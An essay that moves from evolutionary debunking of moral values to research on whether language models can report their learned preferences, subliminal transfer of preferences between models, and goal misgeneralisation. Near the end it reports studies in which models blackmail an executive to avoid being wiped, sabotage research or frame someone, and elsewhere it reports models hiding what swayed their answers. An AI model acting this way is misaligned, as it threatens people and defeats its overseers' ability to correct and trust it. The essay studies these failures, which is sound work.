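The psychologist Joshua Greene distrusts the intuition that it is wrong to push one man off a footbridge to save five. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), he traces it to something like the cached values of reinforcement learning. Shoving people usually ends badly, so it feels bad even in a thought experiment where it saves lives. Greene once suspected that this reaction was innate. He now thinks it is mostly learned, but he doesn't trust it more for that reason.

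Greene's broader case against rule-based morality depends on these judgements coming from quick intuition, and the evidence for that is mixed. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, a 2026 paper on how people make moral decisions, reports that the link between intuition and these judgements is often small and inconsistent across studies.

Selective arguments have the advantage of leaving some values in place with which to judge the others, but the values they spare may not pass the same test. A utilitarian who wants to reduce everyone's suffering presumably thinks suffering is bad, and natural selection explains that belief at least as easily as it explains people's horror at pushing someone off a bridge.

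### Does the debunker need the beliefs under attack?

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova discusses two people who hold the same belief about an American president, one because of a history teacher and the other because of a hypnotist. Only the second should give it up, and Vavova prefers to explain this by saying that learning about the hypnotist gives him good reason to think he is wrong. The alternative explanation is that he has no good reason to think the belief true without relying on something in question. By that standard, nobody could trust their senses, since we can check our senses only by using them. On Vavova's view, people need not give up a value just because they cannot show that it had a good origin, since it is up to the debunker to produce evidence of error.

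Vavova then asks whether we may rely on any moral beliefs when we assess that evidence. If we may, we can say that pain is bad and survival is good, notice that selection pushed us towards both beliefs, and use them to correct our other moral beliefs. If we may not, we cannot tell whether true moral beliefs differ from adaptive ones. We think they differ because we already hold some moral beliefs. For example, suspicion of people who look different may once have been adaptive, but we believe that racism is wrong. Without relying on any such belief, we could not rule out that morality is about something else entirely, including fitness. Either way, general scepticism does not follow.

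The first option can look like cheating. If an optometrist says that your colour vision may be faulty, you can't show that it works by pointing to a chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue to you. Vavova accepts that this comparison has force and doesn't try to settle whether moral assumptions are legitimate, because the dilemma is meant to work either way.

The second option may demand too much of the debunker. Suppose a woman learns that a pill made her believe that a distant planet has 43 moons, and that the pill's maker drew the number from a hat. She can tell that she is probably wrong while knowing almost nothing about the planet, as long as she assumes that it could have had many other numbers of moons. A debunker could similarly say that there are many possible moralities and that selection would have led us to the right one only by luck. Vavova answers that pointing to the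 many ways we could be wrong is ordinary scepticism, which needs no facts about evolution. This answer seems to overlook that the woman has learned something specific about where her belief came from. But she also knows what numbers are like, and it is unclear how someone without any moral beliefs could know which moralities are possible.

### A third factor

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, David Enoch defends realism but accepts that realists must explain how anyone could know independent truths about value. According to a summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), he looks for a third factor that connects evolution with moral truth, since two things can go together without either causing the other if a third is responsible for both. Selection gave us values that favour survival, so if survival is at least somewhat good, many of those values will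 be roughly correct, even though no moral truth ever influenced anyone's brain.

Enoch does not think there is much to explain, since even realists agree that people often get morality wrong. If our ancestors started with values slightly better than chance, later generations could have improved them by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies.

An obvious objection is that it was very lucky that selection favoured something good. Enoch answers that selection could hardly have favoured anything else. He adds that his account needs only one coincidence, rather than one for each correct belief. That is progress, but a reader of Philosophical Disquisitions objected that reproduction is only one parameter and may reveal little about the rest of morality. It might explain how we know that we should feed our children, for example, but not how we know what we owe to strangers.

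Street also replies to realists who start from the badness of pain. If a creature could be in pain without minding it, a drug might make a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, and it is hard to believe that the sensation would still give him a reason to stop it. But if pain is by definition something the creature dislikes, its badness depends on the creature's attitude. This is persuasive about pain, but it does not show that everything else of value depends on attitudes too.

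### Origins that speak in a value's favour

Some people cannot justify their intuitions because they have learned more than they can say. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) describes the emotional system behind moral intuitions as a flexible learning system rather than a set of automatic reactions. One of his examples, which Greene retells, is a defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she senses that she is losing the jury, so she drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her sense that she was losing came from years of experience that she could not have put into words.

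Railton thinks that people who condemn the siblings Julie and Mark but can't explain why may sense that the two were risking serious damage to their relationship.

Greene agrees that learning can produce good intuitions, but only when the experience is representative and the feedback rewards the right things. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. An instructor who wants fish that are hard to catch will train people differently from one who wants fish that taste good. Greene therefore trusts moral intuitions more in everyday dealings within a group than in disputes between groups, where each side's training may only have strengthened its prejudices.

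Lawyers get feedback from whether they win their cases, but it is less clear what feedback guides moral learning. If it is mostly praise and blame from neighbours, people will learn to agree with their neighbours, as the man from the mill town was thoroughly trained to do. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accordingly argues that having a sophisticated learning mechanism is not enough to justify philosophers in relying on their intuitions. Railton's evidence does make it more likely that an intuition of unknown origin was formed reliably, which would raise *s* in the earlier example, but how much depends on the feedback.

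A value may also have begun for good reasons that no longer apply. Smyth argued in 2017, against Joyce, Jesse Prinz and Philip Kitcher, that what a practice originally did for people shows what it does now only if the relevant conditions still hold. Queloz replies that a favourable genealogy like Williams's avoids the problem by starting from needs that any human society has, such as the need to share information. This reply works better for honesty than for a rule against leaving town, because the great-grandparents' reason for that rule lost some of its force once the old had pensions and their children could visit by train.

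The objection can also support the value. If the mill has closed and the feeling now keeps a struggling town alive, we can learn little from the owners' motives about what the feeling does today.

### What a value has to answer to

Whether an unreliable origin matters depends on whether there are independent facts about what is worth valuing. If there are, the man from the mill town is like the person who took the pill. He would have learned the same thing from the mill whatever the facts were, so he should look for better evidence. If what is valuable for him depends on his own deepest attitudes, he has no such facts to miss. As Vavova points out, people who hold that our values determine what is valuable need not worry about where those values came from.

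This is most plausible for the values at the end of Hume's chains of reasons. A man who hates pain isn't trying to describe anything, so learning that natural selection made him hate it doesn't show that he has made a mistake.

Still, views of this kind do not protect every value. On a view like Street's, a value has to survive reflection, which may include reflection on its origin. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop this belief once she knew enough about evolution, then it is mistaken by her own standards. The man from the mill town may care about not being used. If he does, that value gives him a reason to reconsider when he learns the story of the mill. If he learns everything about the mill and still finds it shameful to leave, a view like Street's gives him no further reason to change his mind. In his case, the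 percentages in the table could measure only how likely the feeling is to survive such reflection.

Vavova later argued that the debunking argument does not require realism. It applies to anyone who thinks that some true moral beliefs are not adaptive, including many people who reject realism. Dale and Saad add that the claim that values depend on our attitudes is supposed to be true whatever we think of it, so evolution might have misled us about that too. This second worry seems weaker, because it is hard to see why our ancestors' survival would have depended on their opinions about the nature of value.

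The dispute continues. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson argues that we know many truths about value that do not depend on our minds, and he replies to Street's criticism of one kind of realist. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane argues that even if Williamson is right, knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If so, a person could know all the facts about value and still have to decide what to care about.

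### Debunking arguments and the values of AI systems

Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments complicate AI developers' choice of which values their systems should act on. If the evolutionary origins of human values discredited them all, nobody could say which ones to use. Telling a system to follow whatever moral theory is true would not help, because that instruction also rests on a value judgement.

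Less sweeping debunking arguments could still change the choice. For example, people might want to ignore the interests of digital minds because of a bias that evolved to suit the partners available to our ancestors. That would be a reason not to build the bias into a procedure for combining people's preferences. Even a developer who only wants to give people what they prefer may have to consider debunking arguments, since some people would prefer a system that considers them.

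A capable system might also come across these arguments and change its own values. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could hide the arguments, because the premises are scattered through large datasets and a system might take their absence as a sign that they are important. Training a system to respond to good debunking arguments is also risky. A system that learned to reject favouritism towards our own species might go on to reject people's special concern for friends and family. It might also notice that humans gave it its values, often for reasons unrelated to truth.

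On one view, it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct response would not make a dangerous system safe. This advice assumes that people can correct the system later and that its starting values are tolerable, since preserving terrible values would also be dangerous.

To put this caution into practice, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They suggest a trial with three copies of a language model, perhaps a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show the copies made-up evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, and that this belief has nothing to do with moral truth. The copies would then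 vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. A single vote against would block the action.

Dale and Saad present this as a conjecture to test by experiment, and accept that it would not suit situations such as motorway driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as acting. It also depends on the members making different mistakes. Three copies of one model have learned from much the same data, so they may make the same mistakes even when given different moral theories to defend.

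## Can language models report the values they have learned?

A language model can defend utilitarianism in one conversation and attack it in the next, so its statements about ethics are a poor guide to its preferences, and its choices are a better one. Researchers can also control what shapes those choices far more closely than they could with a child. They can give a model a new preference, record exactly how they did it, and then ask the model about that preference.

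A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training makes many small changes to them. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, describes the usual stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations, and often adjust it again to favour the kind of answer that people have marked as better. Training can produce a preference that nobody wrote down. If the better of two answers is usually the more cautious one, the model will become more cautious, even if no example contains the word "cautious". Like a cached value, the parameters store the result without a record of how it was reached, so the finished model "carries no visible mark of this history of decisions" (Šekrst, 2026).

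Suppose that training has left a model with a preference for quiet hotels. It might be able to report three different things:

- **The preference:** it prefers quiet hotels.
- **What drove a choice:** it picked this hotel because it was quieter, and not because it came first on the list.
- **The origin:** it prefers quiet hotels because the choices in its training examples favoured them.

A model could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Researchers often study them separately, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes a model explaining a specific behaviour from a model describing its general traits.

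### Preferences taught only through choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each had to choose between options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as size or ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character without showing it the weights.

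The model then made new choices for each character. It reported how heavily it was weighting each attribute in separate conversations, so it could not infer the weights from its choices. The correlation between its reported weights and those revealed by its choices was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had never seen the characters' choices, so the fine-tuned model's reports were not just guesses about what shoppers usually want.

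After the researchers trained the model on examples of accurate reports about half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. For preferences the model already had, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. They judge the trained model to be about as accurate as people reporting their own weights.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same method to find out when this ability appears. They worked with Qwen3, a family of models whose parameters are public, and tested them repeatedly during training. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, the salesman in Kafka's story who wakes up as an insect, and he is choosing a washing machine. Each machine *x* has a score

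$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \cdot \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Here *xᵢ* is one of the machine's attributes, the fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1, and *pᵢ* is its hidden weight. Suppose Samsa hates noise, which has a weight of −100, and likes expensive machines, so price has a weight of 40. He compares two machines whose other attributes are equal. The cheap, quiet one has 0.1 for noise and 0.2 for price, so it scores −10 + 8 = −2. The expensive, loud one has 0.8 for noise and 1 for price, so it scores −80 + 40 = −40. The model learns only that Samsa picks the quiet one.

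The researchers compared the hidden weights, the weights that best explained the model's choices, and the weights it reported. The table shows the results for the largest model (32 billion parameters) at two points in training.

| Checkpoint | Choices match hidden weights | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the early checkpoint, the model chose much as the characters would but could report little about what it was weighing. At the later checkpoint, its choices were slightly better and its reports were far better, although the training contained no examples of reports.

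Smaller models learned to choose about equally well, at around 0.9, but never learned to report accurately. Before training, all but the smallest had described their choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. The random weights broke that connection. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports even correlated negatively with choices, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain. Ignorance alone would have given a correlation near zero.

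The delay between choosing and reporting does not occur in every model. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 4, a family of models from Google. Again, only the large model became good at both tasks. But in its training runs, either the two abilities improved together or the reports stayed poor.

The delay may also depend on the model having to answer immediately. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, but the researchers switched this off in the main experiments. When they switched it on for testing, the reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though they tried this with only one training run. A person who has to answer immediately may likewise fail to state a preference that she could have worked out with a little thought.

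### Why a preference might guide choice before a model can state it

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the largest Qwen3 model in the experiment has 64. Atkinson and colleagues left its original parameters unchanged and trained small additions, called adapters, in each layer. They then removed the adapters from some layers to see how the model's choices and reports changed. In the later model, which reported accurately, the effects of removal appeared five or six layers earlier than in the early model. The preferences had apparently moved towards the beginning of the network.

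This suggests that the model's existing means of putting information into words may be able to use a preference only if it is stored early enough. A preference stored later could still influence the choice between A and B, but would come too late for the model to describe it.

To test this, the researchers used a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately when they trained all its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When they trained only later layers, the correlation was about zero or negative. This is good evidence that the location of a preference affects whether a model can report it, but it doesn't explain why preferences moved earlier in the larger model.

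A report can also be accurate without depending on the preference it describes, because a model might learn the choice and the matching report separately. Atkinson and colleagues therefore trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. In each pair, one model started from the early checkpoint and reported badly, while the other started from the late checkpoint and reported well.

They then measured how much each part of the adapters contributed to each task. The similarity between the two tasks' contributions averaged 0.34 in the good reporters and 0.08 in the bad ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the good reporters, but on layer 49 in the bad ones. The two groups' scores overlap, however, so the measure is not enough to determine whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

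If this explanation is right, the early model is like someone who knows how a clarinet sounds but cannot describe it. The information affects what the model does, but the model cannot put it into words.

### Do models know their own tendencies?

Jan Betley and colleagues tested broader tendencies in 2025. According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of, for example, risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models then described themselves as having the tendency they had been trained on, although no example had said what they were like. They may have had some access to their own tendencies, or training them to take risks may also have trained them to call themselves risk-takers. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned into harmful behaviour rated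 themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings shifted back after further training made the models safer.

Extra training can get models to report what they have learned, but it can also produce false reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an adapter that gets models to name behaviours that researchers have implanted in them. When attached to models without those behaviours, it often led them to claim behaviours they did not have.

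In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) doubt that such descriptions are about the model giving them. They studied nine kinds of behaviour in models from six laboratories. One was how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, a rate that varies with the subject of the question. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then looked for other ways to predict the same rates.

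| Who answered and about whom | Information given | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Record of its own past behaviour | 0.19 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

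Models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI in general. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most advanced models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones.

These results are compatible with those of Atkinson and colleagues because the tasks are so different. The model choosing for Samsa had been trained to make that kind of choice, and the question listed the five attributes that mattered. Blandfort and Pawar's models had to forecast how often they would do something across many situations, and a well-trained assistant is unlikely to admit to some of the behaviours. One model predicted that it would give in to objections 0% of the time in every subject. A constant prediction like this scores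 zero, so the 0.04 probably reflects denial as well as ignorance.

The researchers also trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training. For now, a model's report about a specific preference named in the question is more trustworthy than its account of its general character.

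### Noticing what is going on inside

Models often fail to say what drove a particular answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) studied cases in which a user's suggestion changed a model's answer. Nine of eleven leading models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of these cases. GPT-5.5 credited it in 55%, but also in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Similarly, the shoppers never mentioned that the position of the stockings on the table had influenced their choice. Models may also leave out the suggestion because they have learned that admitting to such influence looks bad.

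A model that could observe its own processing might report its values more accurately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests for this ability by planting "thoughts" in Anthropic's models. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity as it read text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity as it read a comparison text. Adding the difference to the model's activity in another conversation should plant the idea of capital letters. The prompt explained that this might happen and asked whether the model noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted idea about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that they may have invented other details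 of their answers.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspect that models detect only that something is odd. They added trials in which they did not alter the model's internal activity but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had done well on a test like Lindsey's often mistook these trials for planted thoughts. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. The researchers could not test Lindsey's models, which are not available for this kind of experiment.

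Language models may sometimes fail to report things they can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3, an earlier Google model, detected 10.8% of planted thoughts. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that training models to deny having thoughts also inhibits true reports. A model that doesn't report a preference may therefore still have information about it.

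These experiments on planted thoughts all concern passing states, whereas values last. Singh and colleagues accept that the models choosing for Macbeth were not inferring their weights from the prompt, but note that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing anything as they answered. Stored knowledge would still be enough for a faithful self-report. A woman who says she dislikes crowds is usually repeating something she has known about herself for years, without examining her mind first.

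### Where a preference came from

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a model, the "teacher", that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
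2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything other than properly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Students trained in this way sometimes name cats much more often than before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect and found it for politicians too. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and one of the three models tested showed almost no effect.

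The preference is hard to detect in the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell lists written by a panda-loving model from ordinary ones, but it did barely better than guessing. Part of the signal may lie in slight differences in how often each number appears. In experiments with a much smaller model, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that artificial lists copying only these frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the effect.

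The numbers can carry an attitude as well as a topic. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students named crimson as their favourite 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends on training adapters of a suitable size and disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters, so it may be rare in practice. Atkinson and colleagues also trained adapters, so the delay they observed might not appear with other training methods.

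Although the effect is fragile, it shows that a value's origin can be completely hidden from the agent that holds it. The student never saw the instruction about cats, and even if it could remember every list of numbers in its training, it could not tell from them that the teacher loved cats. The researchers know the origin only because they wrote the instruction, much as the brother of the woman with the watch knows about her night in the hospital because he was there.

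These experiments measured what the students preferred, not whether they could say how they came to prefer it. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a model can name the training that produced one of its preferences. The closest is a small part of *It's Just a Small Weapon*, in which Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained copies of an OpenAI model on different versions of a "constitution", a document that sets out how a model should behave. The versions had the same rules, such as to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones, but one said that the model must follow them because its constitution assigned them, and another said that following them was good for America.

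When the researchers asked the trained models to explain their choices, the model trained on the first version cited its constitution, and the model trained on the second cited benefits to America. The second answer justifies the preference but doesn't explain where it came from. The training material had also spelled out both answers, so the models could give them without any information about how they had acquired their preferences for those cheeses. Similarly, the man from the mill town can repeat that his people have always felt ashamed to leave, because his school taught him that explanation along with the feeling.

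A better test would separate the real origin of a preference from what the model has been taught about it. Researchers could train the same preference for owls into two copies of a model, using essays praising owls for one and lists of numbers for the other. They could then teach both copies that the preference came from essays, and check whether the second copy's reports ever contradict this.

Without such a test, a correct answer about origins is weak evidence that a model knows where its values came from. Some of the fine-tuned models in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) mention their training when asked about themselves. One answered, "My training data includes more examples of unsavory behavior". But the fine-tuned models also contradicted themselves, admitting to bad behaviour in one answer and claiming noble intentions in another. And any model trained on text about AI could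 guess that training shaped its own behaviour.

Researchers with access to the training data can look up part of a model's history without relying on the model's own account. Šekrst traced where models get the habit of denying that they are conscious. The usual phrases were almost absent from the large body of text used at the start of training, but common in the small set of example conversations used later. The models studied were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and developers of leading models do not usually publish the data needed for such a search.

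### Are these terminal values?

The model that chooses a washing machine for Gregor Samsa is choosing on his behalf and need not share his preferences, just as a novelist may know what her villain would buy without wanting it herself. The student model that calls cats its favourite animal is a better candidate for having a value of its own, because the question is about the model itself.

Samsa's score resembles the utility function in Yudkowsky's model because a quiet machine gets more points regardless of what else the quiet might bring. But a language model has also read many stories in which people want quiet so that they can sleep. To test whether the model treats quiet as a means or an end, one could add that Samsa has gone deaf. If the model then ignored noise, it had probably been treating quiet as a means to his comfort. If it kept paying for quiet, it might be treating quiet as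 an end, or it might have acquired a habit, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they disliked.

The answer also depends on what valuing is. If desiring something is only being disposed to bring it about, a model that reliably chooses American companies desires to choose them. Scheffler's account also requires emotions, and nobody knows whether language models have any. Tenen's requires taking things as reasons, and even when a model produces reasons, it may be unclear whether it takes anything as a reason. None of these accounts requires a model to know where its preference came from, so not knowing this does not count against its having values.

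Stability is a more serious problem for subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves. Every training conversation opened with the same message, which identified the student as Qwen, a helpful assistant. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about its favourite animal when the test began with this message, but in only 13% without it. A model with no such training mentioned them in 9%. We would hesitate to say that the student loves wolves when its preference depends so heavily on the opening message.

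## When can a learned value with an opaque origin be trusted?

A preference that disappears when the opening message changes is easy to detect. It is harder to judge an agent that has behaved well whenever it was observed. Suppose a shop assistant has worked alone at a till for ten years and has never taken any money. She may care about honesty, or she may care about her job and know about the camera above the till. Her record fits both explanations because the camera was always on. The two values would lead her to act differently only if she knew the camera was broken.

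An employee's care with money can fit several explanations of what she values without settling which is right, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. A reliable account of how she came to be so careful might help to settle it. If she can't give one, her employer has to find out what she values in some other way.

### The coin and the wall

The standard example in AI research is a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it tended to run to the end and miss the coin.

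| Position of the coin | An agent that wants the coin | An agent that wants to reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| At the end, as in training | Runs to the end and earns 10 | Runs to the end and earns 10 |
| Somewhere else | Goes to the coin and earns 10 | Runs to the end and usually earns 0 |

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. Checking the agent's training reward could not have exposed the problem, because the intended and unintended goals earned the same amount. More levels of the same kind would not have helped either.

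The more often Langosco's team placed the coin at random during training, the more likely the agent was to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. So designers do not have to show an agent every case, but they do have to work out what to vary. That is easy with a coin and a wall, but it would be much harder to list everything that has always gone along with honesty in a model's training.

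*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first learned the usual way, with the coin always at the end of the level, and then kept learning without reward information in levels where the coin was elsewhere. This agent did pursue the coin. It could learn from the new levels that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but not which one it was supposed to pursue. Its preference for the coin therefore presumably came partly from how its designers built the learning method.

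The same problem affects language models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists several reasons why the models do not fully match it. One is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

### Hidden from the agent or from its designers

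A value's origin can be hidden from the agent, from the people who shaped the agent, or from both. The researchers who used lists of numbers to teach a student model to like cats knew where that preference came from. The student could not know this, but the researchers could have warned anyone who planned to use it. Nobody knew where early humans' values came from, because natural selection is unplanned and people worked out its effects on them only much later.

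Knowing how an agent was trained, however, is not enough to know its values. Langosco's team chose the reward, designed the levels, and could have replayed every step of training, but they still had to move the coin to find out what goal the agent had learned.

Developers of language models face a similar difficulty even when they train a model on one clearly named value. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the document Anthropic uses to describe the character it wants its model Claude to have. They trained separate copies of four other models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, and used dilemmas in which two values conflict to test how the training affected the other values. A copy's score for a value was the share of the gap to 100% that the training closed. For example, a copy that acted on a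 value in 60% of the relevant dilemmas before training and 80% afterwards scored 0.5. A negative score meant that the copy acted on the value less often after training.

The researchers then tried to predict these side effects without doing the training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions was almost useless as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.05 with the actual effects. Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45, where the best possible for this kind of method was about 0.89. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Someone who read "trained for empathy" in a developer's accurate records would not guess this side effect.

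### How sturdy are learned values?

Many AI safety researchers expect such surprises to become dangerous. They think a learning process that rewards behaviour is likely to produce a proxy, a value that correlates with the intended one in training but differs from it. A common example is the human taste for sweetness, which stopped being a good guide to food once confectioners made sweets that satisfied it better than any fruit.

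On this view, a proxy fails when a capable agent pursues it, because the agent will look for the easiest ways to satisfy the proxy, and these often have the least to do with its original purpose. A capable agent also changes its surroundings, so its designers can't test it in advance in all the situations it will create.

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think this picture underrates learned values. People's values also came from a process that nobody supervised. Fairly simple things, such as a sweet taste or a smiling face, trigger the brain's innate rewards, yet people grow up to care about their daughters, their friends and the truth. Few parents would swap their daughter for a pill that gave them the same pleasure. Pope and Turner's explanation is that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, but doesn't thereby become what the learner wants. A learner acquires many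 values, each more active in some situations than in others, and no single proxy controls them all.

Pope has also argued that an agent of this kind would use its existing values to judge new ones, rather than simply misapply the old ones in a new situation. Suppose a man values kindness and not stealing, but can't decide from these values which charity to support. He considers adopting utilitarianism, which would let him decide, but notices that it would sometimes recommend stealing. His existing values give him a reason to limit the new one to choices about charity, amend it, or reject it. Pope thinks that much of moral philosophy consists of such negotiations between values, and that learning systems in general would have reason to conduct them. If so, an AI system whose values only partly overlapped with ours might still give our concerns some weight.

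Critics replied that values can differ in many respects at once, so small errors in each could leave almost no overlap. Pope conceded this difficulty but thought partial overlap was still much easier to achieve than an exact match. Another critic doubted that the negotiations would happen by default. Moral reasoning comes easily to people because they have instincts for following and challenging norms. Without these instincts, a system might apply a value badly in a new situation and have no standard for judging the result wrong.

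The human evidence supports Pope and Turner on one important point, that crude rewards can produce lasting values about things in the world. But those values are not necessarily the intended ones. If natural selection had been a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, contraception would count as a failure of the design. Pope answers that it is fairer to compare people's values with the rewards in their own brains, and he expects AI systems to match their rewards a little better than people do. Even a perfect match would not guarantee the intended value, though. The agent that Langosco's team trained learned to run to the end of every level, which matched the rewards it received in training but was not the goal they intended.

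Knowing how other people behave also gives people a reason to trust a stranger. The origins of her values are as opaque as anyone's, but she has much the same brain as everybody else and probably had a similar childhood. If most people stay honest after a promotion or a sudden inheritance, she may well do so too. People don't have this reason to trust a new kind of AI system, because there is no large population of similar systems with a long record. Later models built in much the same way may eventually provide such a record, as long as developers don't keep changing how they train them.

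### Teaching the reasons

Developers have begun to give models reasons as well as instructions. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and is used in its training. The constitution explains Anthropic's intentions and reasoning because the company expects this to work better than a list of instructions alone. It generally favours good judgment over strict rules, and it gives an example of how a rule can teach the wrong thing. Suppose a model must recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this does the person no good. The model might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The designers meant the rule to serve the user, but the behaviour is equally consistent with self-protection.

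OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions run out. The company is exploring training methods that would teach models why the principles matter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

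Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's values as rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI also limits how a model may act on its understanding of what users want. If the model expects a user to regret sending an angry email, it can raise the matter, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. A model with a mistaken idea of what people really want would do less damage under this rule than if it were free to act on that idea.

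The best evidence that reasons help comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can do as it is told or try to blackmail the executive. In two other tests, it has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

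The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did nothing wrong. For a second set, they gave the AI writing the answers extra instructions to, for example, think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training, so the model saw only the answers. These answers also avoided wrongdoing, but more of them discussed the ethics of the situation. In a third set, the AI faced no temptation and gave thoughtful advice to users who did.

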